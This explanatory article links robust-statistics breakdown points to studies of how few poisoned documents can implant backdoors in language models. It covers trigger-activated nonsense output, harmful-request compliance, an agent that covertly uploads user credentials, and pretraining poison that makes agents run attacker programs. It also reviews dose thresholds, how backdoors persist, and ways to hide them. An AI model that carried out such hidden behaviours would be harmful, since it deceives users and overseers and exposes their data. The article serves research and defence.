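# Breakdown points and how little poisoned data implants a behaviour

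## What is a breakdown point, and what does it mean to poison training data?

Robust statistics studies how estimates behave when part of the data is wrong. One of its central measures is the breakdown point, the smallest share of bad data that can make an estimator (any rule that turns a sample into an estimate, such as taking the average) give an arbitrary or useless value. Data poisoning means deliberately placing bad examples in the data a machine-learning system learns from. The two subjects developed decades apart, the first around errors of measurement and copying and the second around attackers, but both concern how much bad data is enough to do serious damage. Since 2025, experiments have shown that about 250 poisoned documents can install a hidden behaviour in a language model, however much clean text surrounds them. Whether the older theory predicts such a result depends on how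 one defines bad data and breakdown.

### Models of bad data

Statisticians took up the problem because ordinary data sets are dirtier than textbooks assume. *Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1973) cites figures of about 10% "wild shots" in engineering data, 8 to 12% gross errors in a spot check of a clinic's medical data, and 5% certain plus 2% suspected errors in seismogram readings. Much smaller amounts can change which statistical method works best. In 1960 the statistician John Tukey considered normally distributed measurements mixed with a small fraction of others three times as spread out. On purely normal data, the standard deviation is the best measure of spread, and the mean absolute deviation is only 88% as efficient. Mixing in 0.18% of the more spread-out measurements is enough to make the mean absolute deviation more efficient. *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*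 (Huber, 2002) says Tukey was apparently the first to recognise how sensitive conventional procedures are to such minor departures from normality.

Peter Huber had turned the idea into a general model in 1964. Let P be the distribution of the clean data and Q any other distribution at all. Every observation then comes from the mixture

(1 − ε)P + εQ,

so that it is good with probability 1 − ε and comes from Q otherwise. The number ε is the contamination fraction. Whoever picks Q does so without seeing the sample and can only add outliers to it; Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, call this adversary oblivious. The number of bad points is also left to chance. As *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) points out, ε fixes only the expected number, εN in a sample of N, and puts no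 limit on the actual one. To illustrate: with 10,000 observations and ε at 1%, one expects 100 bad points and will usually get somewhere between 80 and 120.

Other models fix the number of bad points. In one, an adversary adds k points to N clean ones, which makes the bad share k/(N + k). In another, the adversary replaces points. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2024) describes the harshest version, the strong contamination model, in which the adversary inspects all n clean observations and then replaces any εn of them with values of its choosing. This adversary can tailor the bad points to the good ones and remove inconvenient good points, neither of which Huber's model allows.

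Kamath lists data poisoning as one of the malicious sources of contamination. Someone who poisons web text can read much of the public web before writing anything, so they are not oblivious, but they can rarely delete other people's pages. The closest of these models is probably an adversary who sees the data and adds to it.

### The definition and where it came from

Frank Hampel introduced the breakdown point in a 1968 doctoral thesis at Berkeley and published it in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness* (Hampel, 1971). The thesis was largely about approximating an estimator by a straight line near the assumed model. In *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, Hampel (2005) recalled wanting some indication of how far from the model that approximation stays useful. The simplest candidate was the distance to the nearest point at which the estimate goes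 to infinity. Hampel defined the breakdown point for whole distributions, which amounts to assuming an unlimited sample, and thought this more informative than any formula for a particular sample size.

Most people now meet the concept in the finite-sample form that David Donoho and Huber gave it in 1983. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, state it roughly as follows. Take a sample x of n values and an estimator T, and let y stand for any sample that an adversary can make from x by altering at most k values. Then

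breakdown point of T at x = (1/n) · min { k : sup |T(x) − T(y)| = ∞ },

where the supremum (sup) runs over all such samples y. In words: find the smallest number of replacements that can push the estimate past every bound, and divide it by the sample size. The asymptotic breakdown point is the limit of this share as n grows. The same definition extends to regression, where the estimate is a set of fitted coefficients.

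One can also define the breakdown point by adding k bad points to the sample rather than replacing existing points, which makes the bad share k/(n + k) instead of k/n. Serfling (2009) proved in *Inequalities Relating Addition and Replacement Type Finite Sample Breakdown Points* that the two versions can differ slightly in a finite sample but agree in the limit wherever the limits exist. Some texts, including the lecture notes *Short course on robust statistics* (2025), follow a different convention and report the largest share of bad points that cannot ruin the estimator, so an estimator that one bad point can ruin gets the value 0. From here on, the term means the smallest share that can ruin the estimator, which is 1/n in that case.

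### Ten patients and a corrupted average

Hampel used a small sample from 1905 that records how many more hours ten patients slept with one sleeping drug than with another. From largest to smallest, the differences are 4.6, 2.4, 1.8, 1.4, 1.3 (twice), 1.2, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.0. Their mean is 1.58 and their median is 1.30. The 4.6 looks suspicious even before anyone tampers with the data, and leaving it out lowers the mean to 1.24.

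Now suppose, as an invented illustration, that an adversary replaces the smallest values one after another with 1,000.

| Values replaced | Share of sample | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.58 | 1.30 |
| 1 | 10% | 101.58 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 20% | 201.50 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 30% | 301.40 | 2.10 |
| 4 | 40% | 401.28 | 3.50 |
| 5 | 50% | 501.15 | 502.30 |

One replacement is enough to ruin the mean, and if the false value were one million instead of 1,000, the mean would exceed 100,000. With four replacements, the median is 3.50 whether the false values are a thousand or a million, because it depends only on the two middle values, which are both still genuine. A fifth replacement makes one of those middle values false. The breakdown point is therefore 1/10 for the mean and 5/10 for the median.

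The mean of n observations has breakdown point 1/n. Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, give the median's exact breakdown point as (n + 1)/2, rounded down to a whole number and then divided by n. As n grows, the mean's breakdown point tends to 0 and the median's to 1/2. One bad value can shift the mean arbitrarily far whether there are ten observations or a million, but the same shift requires a more extreme value in the larger sample. To shift the mean of a million observations by one unit, the adversary needs a point about a million units away.

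No estimator can have a higher breakdown point than the median if it has the natural property that adding a constant to every observation adds the same constant to the estimate. The lecture notes *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003) prove this by shifting half of the sample by an enormous amount. The result could be the original sample with one half corrupted, or a shifted copy of the original with the other half corrupted. An estimator that withstood corruption of half the data would have to return a value near the centre of both, which is impossible because the adversary can make the two centres arbitrarily far apart.

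Without that property, the definition can give silly answers. A rule that returns 7 for every sample has a breakdown point of 1, because no data can move it. The same holds for any quantity that cannot leave a bounded range. Davies and Gather construct a less trivial example, a least-squares slope clipped to the interval from −n to n, which converges to the right value on clean data and still has a breakdown point of 1. The probability that a language model gives to a word is also bounded, between 0 and 1, so no amount of poisoned data can send it to infinity. For such quantities, "breakdown" has to mean a useless value or one that the attacker chose, and someone has to decide which values count as useless. This fits Hampel's intention that people adapt the breakdown point to the problem at hand.

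### Below the breakdown point

In the table, the median drifts from 1.30 to 3.50 before it breaks down. The breakdown point doesn't measure this drift, which is often what matters in practice, so statisticians use two other measures for it.

The influence function describes the effect of a single point, or more exactly of a vanishingly small share of data at one place. For an estimator T, a distribution F and a location x it is

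IF(x; T, F) = lim [ T((1 − t)F + tΔ_x) − T(F) ] / t as t → 0,

where Δ_x is the distribution with all its weight at x. For the mean this works out to x minus the true mean, which grows without limit as x moves away. For the median it is plus or minus 1/(2f), where f is the density of the data at the median. With standard normal data that comes to about 1.25 however far away x lies. One bad point among n can thus move the median by roughly 1.25/n standard deviations at most. Its effect on the mean is the distance of the point divided by n, which can be anything. The *Short course on robust statistics* reproduces a comparison of Huber's with a bridge: the influence function gives the effect of an infinitesimal disturbance, and the breakdown point the size of disturbance at which the bridge comes down.

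The other measure is the bias that a given contamination fraction can cause. For normal data and Huber's mixture, the same notes derive the worst-case bias of the median in very large samples as

b(ε) = Φ⁻¹( 1 / (2(1 − ε)) ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Putting numbers in gives 0.14 standard deviations at 10% contamination, 0.43 at 25% and 0.97 at 40%. At 50% the bias is infinite. No estimator that shifts along with the data has a smaller worst-case bias.

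Hampel's rule of thumb was that multiplying the influence function by ε, the contaminated fraction, gives a very accurate estimate of the bias up to a quarter of the breakdown point, and a usable one a little beyond half. This seems somewhat generous for the median. At 12.5% contamination, a quarter of the median's breakdown point, the rule gives a bias of 0.16 when the true value is 0.18. At 25%, half the breakdown point, it gives 0.31 when the true value is 0.43.

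These formulas assume unlimited data. For n observations and a share ε of bad points below one third, Kamath shows that the error of the median under strong contamination is at most a constant times (1/√n + ε), with 95% probability. More data shrinks the first term, but the second stays the same if ε does. If the adversary instead has a fixed number m of bad points, then ε = m/n, and the second term shrinks even faster than the first. The effect of a fixed number of bad points on the median therefore shrinks to zero as the sample grows, whereas a single bad point can still move the mean by any amount.

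A high breakdown point can mean less precision on clean data. When the data are normal, the median's variance is about 1.57 times the mean's, so the median needs about 57% more observations to be as precise. Huber thought that insisting uncritically on a breakdown point near 50% was as foolish as using a procedure with one below 5%.

### How a language model learns from documents

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In pretraining, developers gather a corpus of documents, much of it from the web, split the text into tokens, and adjust the parameters so that the model predicts each token from the ones before it. The largest corpora contain trillions of tokens, far more than any staff could read.

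The adjustment works through a loss, a number that is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly. Training software does not go through the corpus one document at a time. It takes a batch of many stretches of text, averages their gradients, and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

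θ_new = θ_old − η · (1/B) · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_B).

Here θ is the vector of parameters, B is the number of examples in the batch, g₁ to g_B are the gradients of the individual examples, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Pretraining repeats this step many thousands of times.

Fine-tuning is a later and much shorter round of training, often on requests paired with good answers. Developers use it to turn a model that only continues text into one that follows instructions or declines dangerous requests. The arithmetic is the same as in earlier training, but the data set is smaller, perhaps thousands of examples instead of billions of documents, and the developer usually knows more about where the examples came from.

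The sum divided by B in the formula is an ordinary mean, the estimator with the worst possible breakdown point. Kamath mentions that mean estimation is a building block for methods including gradient descent, the repeated-step procedure just described. This is the most direct link between robust statistics and the training of language models. It is less clear how much the link implies about a trained model, because the model results from many thousands of such averages, each taken at different parameter values.

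### Backdoors and the attack success rate

An attacker may want to make a model worse overall, or may have the narrower aim of implanting a backdoor, which is a behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. The trigger can be an unusual string of characters, an ordinary phrase, or a broader feature of the text such as its language. The behaviour might be nonsense output, a false claim about one company, or compliance with requests that the model would otherwise refuse. The poisoned examples show the trigger and the behaviour together, and the model learns to link them through ordinary training. Without the trigger, the model behaves much as it would have if it had not been poisoned, so ordinary tests of quality are unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

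Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model shows the implanted behaviour. They take test inputs that were not in the training data, insert the trigger into each, run the model and count the responses that show the behaviour. If 270 of 300 do, the rate is 90%.

That figure means little on its own. A model that behaves the same way on 85% of inputs without the trigger has hardly acquired a backdoor, so careful researchers also report the untriggered rate and some measure of general performance. They also have to decide what counts as a success. This is trivial for a fixed output string. For nonsense text, they might measure how improbable the output is and choose a cut-off. For unsafe answers, a person or another model has to judge each one. Success rates from studies with different criteria are not directly comparable.

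Bounded quantities lack a threshold for breakdown, but we can set one using the attack success rate. We can choose a level, say 50%, and find the smallest number of poisoned documents that reaches it in a corpus of a given size. Dividing that number by the corpus size gives a rough counterpart of the finite-sample breakdown point.

### Counting documents or measuring shares

Classical theory works with fractions because the number of errors it considers grows with the sample. A clerk who miscopies one figure in twenty will do so in long tables as well as short ones, and all the error rates Hampel collected are percentages. Hampel also mentioned that one could expect a count, such as about ten gross errors somewhere in a data set, and said Bayesian statisticians ought to have formalised this kind of statement but had not.

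The number of poisoned documents does not automatically grow with the corpus. An attacker has to write each one, put it where a developer's software will collect it, and hope that it survives filtering. That effort depends on the poison count m, not on the number of clean documents. Poisoning 250 documents takes the same work whether they make up 0.025% of a corpus of a million or 0.000025% of a corpus of a billion.

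Collecting more text protects against poisoning if an attack needs a fixed share of the corpus, but not if it needs a fixed number of documents. An attack that needed 0.1% of the corpus would take about 1,000 documents out of a million but a million out of a billion. If an attack needs a fixed number, the asymptotic breakdown point is zero, but a breakdown point of zero doesn't imply a fixed number. A threshold that grew with the square root of the corpus size would also vanish as a share, yet the attacker would need 1,000 documents in a corpus of a million and about 32,000 in a corpus of a billion.

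## How many poisoned documents does it take to install a behaviour?

Early experiments on poisoned pretraining data could not show whether an attack depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the corpus, because they fixed the share. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang and colleagues assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of the training data, and they trained models of every size on the same amount of text. In practice, developers train larger models on more text, so an attacker who needed a fixed share would need more poisoned documents, which made large models look hard to poison. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested that assumption by fixing the number of poisoned documents while the corpus grew.

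### Seventy-two models

The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model read about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio a 2022 study recommended for making the best use of a fixed computing budget, so the corpus grew from 12 billion tokens for the smallest model to 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two smallest models on half and twice their original number of tokens, which makes eight combinations of model and corpus size. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and ran every configuration with three random seeds, producing 72 models in total.

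The implanted behaviour was to produce nonsense after the trigger. Each poisoned document was ordinary text followed by the trigger and then random tokens. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests would not show up at that stage, since a model without safety training will usually continue a harmful text anyway.

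To measure success they took 300 test prompts, let each model continue them with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. If a model gives the T tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_T, the perplexity is

exp( −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T) / T ).

If a model assigns every token in a text a probability of 1 in 50, the text has a perplexity of 50. Perplexity is low for fluent prose and very high for random tokens. The team counted a rise of more than 50 as a success because the text is noticeably degraded from about that point.

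With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but the attack failed at every size with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. They were enough at every size even though their share of the corpus fell by a factor of 22, from 0.0035% for the 600-million-parameter model to 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

The backdoor also appeared at similar points in training. Models that had completed the same proportion of their training had read the same number of poisoned documents but very different amounts of clean text, and the trigger affected them similarly. The results were most similar with 500 poisoned documents, where the ranges across seeds overlapped for all models.

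### How constant is "near-constant"?

Because only three doses were tested, the threshold for each model is known only to lie between 100 and 250 documents. It could therefore have grown by a factor of up to 2.5 without changing any of the reported successes and failures. Suppose the threshold grows as a power of the corpus size. The corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, a factor of 43, so a 2.5-fold rise over that range corresponds to an exponent of about 0.24. If that trend continued to a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the attacker would need fewer than 700 documents, compared with more than 14,000 if the threshold were a fixed share of the corpus. Even this pessimistic reading of "near-constant" leaves the number small, though the extrapolation is a long one.

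A more serious problem is that the main comparison increased model size and corpus size together. If larger models need fewer examples to learn a behaviour, that could hide a real effect of dilution. Only some runs with the 600-million- and 2-billion-parameter models separated the two, by training on half or double the usual amount of text. The poison worked about equally well in all of these runs, but the corpus varied only fourfold.

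### Batches and forgetting

Seventy-two full training runs are expensive, so Souly and colleagues studied the details on Pythia, an open family of models whose developers published intermediate checkpoints. They resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. These runs lasted only 100 or 300 steps (the paper gives both figures). The researchers varied how many batches contained poisoned examples and how much of each such batch was poisoned, so that the overall share of poisoned examples ranged from 0.1% to 5%. Despite this 50-fold range, attack success rates were similar once the models had seen the same number of poisoned examples.

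The model needed more poisoned examples in total to learn the behaviour when they filled half of a batch than when they filled a tenth. The authors hypothesise that the model needs a certain number of sequential gradient steps on poisoned data, though they did not test this separately. Pythia's batches hold 1,024 sequences, so 1,024 poisoned sequences are spread over about ten steps at a density of 10% but only two at 50%. This effect would matter little to an attacker on the open web, whose documents would rarely land in the same batch.

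In another experiment the researchers fed fully poisoned batches to three Pythia checkpoints, taken after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of the 143,000 training steps. With the learning rate held equal, all three reached a high success rate after about four batches, although the last had already been trained on four times as much clean text as the first. Four batches are about 4,100 sequences, far more than 250 documents. In these results, the number of poisoned samples needed stays constant as clean data grows, but it depends on the behaviour and on how the poison is spread over training.

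Training on clean text after the poison weakens the backdoor. When the team poisoned the latest checkpoint with five batches and then let it finish its normal training, the backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. Backdoors also faded slowly in longer runs, with at least 1,700 clean steps, at rates that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison. They drew no rule from this, because they compared only three mixtures, and one backdoor that at first faded faster than another was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Right after poisoning, the model sometimes switched language in response to strings that only resembled the trigger, but it soon stopped.

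This forgetting is hard to reconcile with a number of documents that stays constant however large the corpus is. In the 13-billion-parameter runs, 250 documents were spread among 260 billion tokens, which is about one per billion tokens, or about one every 500 steps if the batches were the size of Pythia's. The Pythia backdoors faded only partly over a few times that many steps, so much of the effect would usually remain when the next document arrived. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the same 250 documents would be almost 29,000 such steps apart, which is far longer than the decay experiments ran.

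### Fine-tuning on 1,000 to 100,000 examples

Fine-tuning takes little enough compute that researchers can vary the amount of clean data much more widely. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests only when they contained a trigger. They increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the attack's success rate still depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public interface, showed the same pattern but required more poisoned examples. On a language-switching task, the attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo passed 80% success at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the data set contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

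The harmful-request experiment tested dilution only with unrelated material, not with more examples of the correct behaviour. For every poisoned example, the data contained one harmful question without the trigger, followed by a refusal. The clean data that grew a hundredfold consisted of harmless instructions, so the ratio of compliance to refusal among harmful questions stayed at one to one.

In an appendix the team searched for formulas that fit the success rates. For language switching in GPT-3.5 Turbo they obtained

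ASR = (2/n)^(b^m),

where ASR is the attack success rate, n the number of training examples, m the poison count, and b a fitted constant of about 0.9. Solving for the poison count gives

m = [ ln ln(n/2) − ln ln(1/ASR) ] / ln(1/b).

The required number thus grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of n, which is extremely slow. Comparing data sets of different sizes at 80% success cancels out the constant b. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the poison count by 17%, and going to a billion would raise it by only 35%. The formula for Llama gives a rise of about 11% over the first range. The best fit for Pythia did not involve the amount of clean data. The authors caution that other formulas can behave alike within the range they studied and that small changes in the data can produce a different equation. The figure for a billion examples therefore shows how flat the fitted curve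 is and isn't a forecast.

The learning rate mattered much more than the amount of clean data. With 1,000 examples in total, GPT-3.5 Turbo needed about 20 poisoned examples for 80% success at the highest learning rate tested and about 90 at the lowest. An attacker does not control the learning rate and usually does not know it.

The order of the data also mattered. Poison spread evenly through fine-tuning worked best. When the researchers put it all at the beginning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the success rate down almost to zero. Poison at the very end worked if there were at least 100 poisoned examples and the learning rate stayed constant, but failed if the learning rate declined towards the end, as it does in many training schedules. Poison at the end also required fewer examples after 1,000 clean ones than after 10,000, so in this case the amount of clean data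 did change the number required. The researchers had no good explanation for this.

### A behaviour that took 750 examples

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) looked for a threshold for a more elaborate behaviour. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, to work as a software agent that issues commands on a user's computer. Once the system date reached a certain year, the agent was meant to add a command that uploads the user's credentials, without mentioning it in its reply. Across 161 runs, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted the backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests.

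No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that level. With the smallest clean set, 750 poisoned examples make up 49% of the data, so an attacker could control nearly that share and still have too few examples to succeed. Installation became common once there were about 1,000 poisoned examples.

The authors conclude that the count matters and the share does not. Their evidence supports the first half of this better than the second. Grouped by poisoned share, the runs give the following picture:

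| Poisoned share of the data | Runs with the backdoor installed | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 0 of 18 | 0% |
| 15–25% | 2 of 29 | 7% |
| 25–35% | 22 of 48 | 46% |
| 35–45% | 6 of 17 | 35% |
| 45–55% | 12 of 25 | 48% |
| 55–65% | 17 of 20 | 85% |
| 65–100% | 4 of 4 | 100% |

Success rises with the share of poisoned documents, apart from one dip that the paper emphasises. This is unsurprising, because runs with more poisoned documents also tended to have a higher share of them. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, and runs with more clean data also trained for more steps. The experiment shows convincingly that a high share is not enough when the number of poisoned documents is low, but it provides little evidence about what would happen if the clean data grew a thousandfold.

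Near the threshold, the outcome depended heavily on chance. With 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples, four runs that differed only in their random seed reached success rates of 99.7%, 99.6%, 88.6% and 23.1%. Their final training losses were almost identical, so a developer watching the loss would not have noticed the difference. The threshold in this setting is best understood as a range of poisoned-example counts over which success becomes likely.

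Clean data also helped hide the backdoors, which favours the attacker. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of the 36 installed backdoors fired on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples were in the majority, only 7 of 27 fired that rarely, and many fired so often that ordinary use would have exposed them. The model seems to need clean examples to learn when not to produce the implanted behaviour.

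### From pretraining to a working agent

The nonsense and language-switching backdoors are easy to measure straight after poisoning. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then trained the models on clean data to act as agents. After that, a trigger was supposed to make the agent download and run an attacker's program. They trained Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, and poisoned 0.1% of the tokens in the main runs.

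The later training had three stages: supervised fine-tuning to imitate good answers, direct preference optimisation on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning that rewarded commands that solved a task. The two triggers were a rare string of characters and any file path containing a certain company's name, which can occur in ordinary work. The researchers sampled 32 responses to each test prompt and counted a success if at least one contained the malicious command. This measure is more lenient than the usual attack success rate, so the table gives both, averaged over three seeds and measured after the last stage.

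| Model size | Trigger | At least one success in 32 | Success per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | File path | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | File path | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | File path | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| 0.6 billion | Rare string | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | Rare string | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | Rare string | 10.5% | 1.8% |

These figures come from documents that stated the link between trigger and command in prose. Documents that demonstrated it in sample conversations were much less effective. At 4 billion parameters, with the file-path trigger and the same share of poisoned data, their success rate was 3.2%, compared with 92.7% for the prose documents.

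In terms of counts, 0.1% of this corpus is about half a million documents. The team also tried smaller doses, with one run per setting. The results for the rare string, again after all three stages, were as follows:

| Model size | Corpus (tokens) | Poisoned documents | At least one success in 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 250 | 0.0% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 2,500 | 0.1% |
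| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 250 | 0.0% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 1.4% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 20.0% |

With the file-path trigger, 250 documents gave 0.0% at all three model sizes, and 2,500 gave 0.0% at the two smaller ones. So 250 documents, the well-known figure, did not produce a working backdoor in any of the five runs that used that many. The researchers measured these small-dose runs only after the later training, so the models may never have learned the behaviour from 250 documents, or they may have learned it and then lost it.

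The paper emphasises that 2,500 documents, 0.0005% of the corpus, still had a measurable effect on the 4-billion-parameter model, which never issued the command on the same tasks without the trigger. But with the trigger, it issued the command in only 0.07% of responses, about one in 1,400. That rate might be enough for an attacker with many targets, though it is far below the standard of a 50% success rate.

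The table contains some evidence of dilution, but it is too weak to rely on. The same 50,000 documents gave 20.8% in a corpus of 40 billion tokens and 0.8% in one of 100 billion, even though the second model was larger. In the main runs, however, the 1.7-billion-parameter model was trained on about ten times as many poisoned documents as the model that gave 20.8%, at four times the share, and averaged only 4.0%, with individual seeds between 0.3% and 9.4%. Neither the count nor the share can explain that lower average, and the variation between single runs is probably large enough to produce both results.

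### Does later training remove a backdoor?

In the main runs of Hu and colleagues, clean training barely changed the backdoor's success rate once the backdoor had appeared. For the 4-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger, the share of prompts with at least one success was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Directly after pretraining it had averaged 30.2%, because the model did not yet know the format in which agents receive requests and issue commands. Supervised fine-tuning taught it that format, which let it show the backdoor along with its other abilities.

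In earlier, less alarming results, Souly and colleagues trained their poisoned models on further examples in which a user asks a question in German and receives an answer in English. Between 50 and 100 of these examples substantially weakened the German-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose success rate fell below 30% after 100, and 2,000 brought it nearly to zero in Pythia. However, these examples directly oppose the implanted behaviour, so a developer who doesn't know what the backdoor does cannot write them on purpose. Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that backdoors for producing nonsense survived later training, while backdoors for complying with harmful requests mostly did not. This may be because safety training consists largely of refusals of harmful requests, which directly oppose the second kind of backdoor, and contains nothing about random tokens.

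On this view, whether a backdoor survives depends less on how much later training there is than on whether that training happens to cover the situation in which the backdoor acts. Hu and colleagues' agents fit this pattern, because their later training taught them to use a command line but included nothing that would change what they had learned earlier about particular file paths.

### Larger models learn from fewer examples

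The agent experiments also help separate the effect of model size from that of corpus size, which rose together in the 72-model study. In the main runs, all three models trained on 100 billion tokens with the same poisoned share, and poisoning success rose steeply with model size. Bowen and colleagues reported in 2024 that larger models are more susceptible to poisoned fine-tuning data, and Souly and colleagues consider their own results compatible with this. They reason that if more clean data dampens a poison at least slightly, larger models' greater susceptibility must offset that effect.

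The constant count may therefore be the sum of two opposing effects, dilution by clean text and the greater ability of large models to learn from rare examples. This makes no practical difference to a developer who enlarges the model and the corpus together. But a developer who trains a small model on a very large corpus, as is common because small models are cheap to run, would get the dilution without the offsetting effect.

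### Where dilution does matter

The clearest evidence of dilution comes from research on memorisation. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters on either 100 or 500 billion tokens. They inserted the same book passages, biographies, test questions and other texts into both corpora, each between 1 and 256 times, and held some back for comparison. The insertions made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger. For the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens memorised the texts less well on nearly all the tests than the one trained on 100 billion. They recommend diluting sensitive data in a larger corpus to protect privacy, which is the opposite of what the poisoning results would suggest.

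Timing also had a strong effect. The final 1-billion-parameter model had not retained texts inserted only during the first quarter of training, but it had memorized more when they were inserted only during the last quarter than when they were spread throughout. This is consistent with how the Pythia backdoors faded under clean training. Larger models again needed fewer copies.

Several differences could reconcile these findings with a near-constant poison count. Wei and colleagues enlarged the corpus fivefold without enlarging the model, so nothing offset the dilution. They also used graded measures, such as the probability a model gives to a passage, which can detect a slight weakening. If raising perplexity by 50 counts as success, a backdoor that raises it by 200 could weaken a good deal and still count as a success. The tasks also differ, because a biography contains many separate facts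 that the model has to retain, while a nonsense backdoor requires only one crude association. Running both kinds of test in the same models would show how much each difference contributes, but nobody has done this.

Diluting poisoned data with clean data can also make the poison more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German, and a copy of the model fine-tuned on them alone never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others. Extra training steps do not explain this, because equally long training on the 5,000 lists alone had no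 effect.

With the data set fixed at 30,000 lists, the success rate was zero when none or all of the lists were poisoned and peaked at 58.7% when 30% were. The clean data had to resemble the poison, because the effect disappeared when the researchers replaced the clean number lists with general instructions. The effect also required at least about 500 poisoned lists, even with 100,000 clean ones. This fits with *SilentCall*'s finding that backdoors were quieter in data with more clean examples. In both cases, clean examples of the same kind show the model that the behaviour depends on the trigger.

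More clean data lowered the success rate again once the poisoned share was so low that a batch contained fewer than one poisoned example on average. That limit cannot be universal, since the 13-billion-parameter model learned its backdoor from one poisoned document per billion tokens, which is far less than one per batch. But the two behaviours are very different, because random text after a trigger is obvious, while the traces of German in a list of numbers are too faint for any reader to find.

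Clarke and colleagues also cite an earlier case in which the proportion of poisoned data seemed to matter. In 2023, Rando and Tramèr found that a general backdoor for harmful requests failed when less than about 5% of the preference data was poisoned. Preference data normally trains a separate model whose scores for answers then guide the language model, so the poison has to act through an additional step.

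For damage to a model's general quality, the share is clearly the natural measure. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a fraction ε of the pretraining tokens and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity followed a power law, approximately

Δ = C · ε^a,

in which both C and a changed with model size and over the course of training. They also prove that if the training objective depends smoothly on ε, then under standard conditions a should equal 2, and they explain why real models can deviate from this. With an exponent of 2, spreading the same amount of poison through ten times as much text would cut the damage a hundredfold. An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything therefore does have to keep pace with the corpus. The near-constant count applies to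 behaviours behind a trigger.

### What the experiments leave open

The largest corpus in the 72-model study had 260 billion tokens. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion, nearly 60 times as many. Dilution should be easiest to see in a small model trained on a huge corpus, but the study never went beyond 40 tokens per parameter, so that case is almost unexplored. A few runs with a 600-million-parameter model at several hundred tokens per parameter would test it with relatively little compute.

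The behaviours were simple, since nonsense, a change of language and a single fixed command all take the same form each time. Souly and colleagues ask whether more complex behaviours require more data. The later studies suggest they do, with about 500 examples for the hidden German trait and 750 or more for the credential upload, but the studies differ in so many other ways that the comparison is loose. Hu and colleagues point out that nobody has shown whether pretraining poison can implant a behaviour that adapts to its context, such as writing a subtle flaw to suit each program an agent edits.

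No experiment has combined a few hundred poisoned documents, a large model and realistic later training. The study that used so few documents did only limited tests of whether the backdoor survived further training. The study that included full agent training used models of at most 4 billion parameters and mostly hundreds of thousands of poisoned documents. Many developers also train on higher-quality text between pretraining and fine-tuning, and the effect of this stage on backdoors is unknown.

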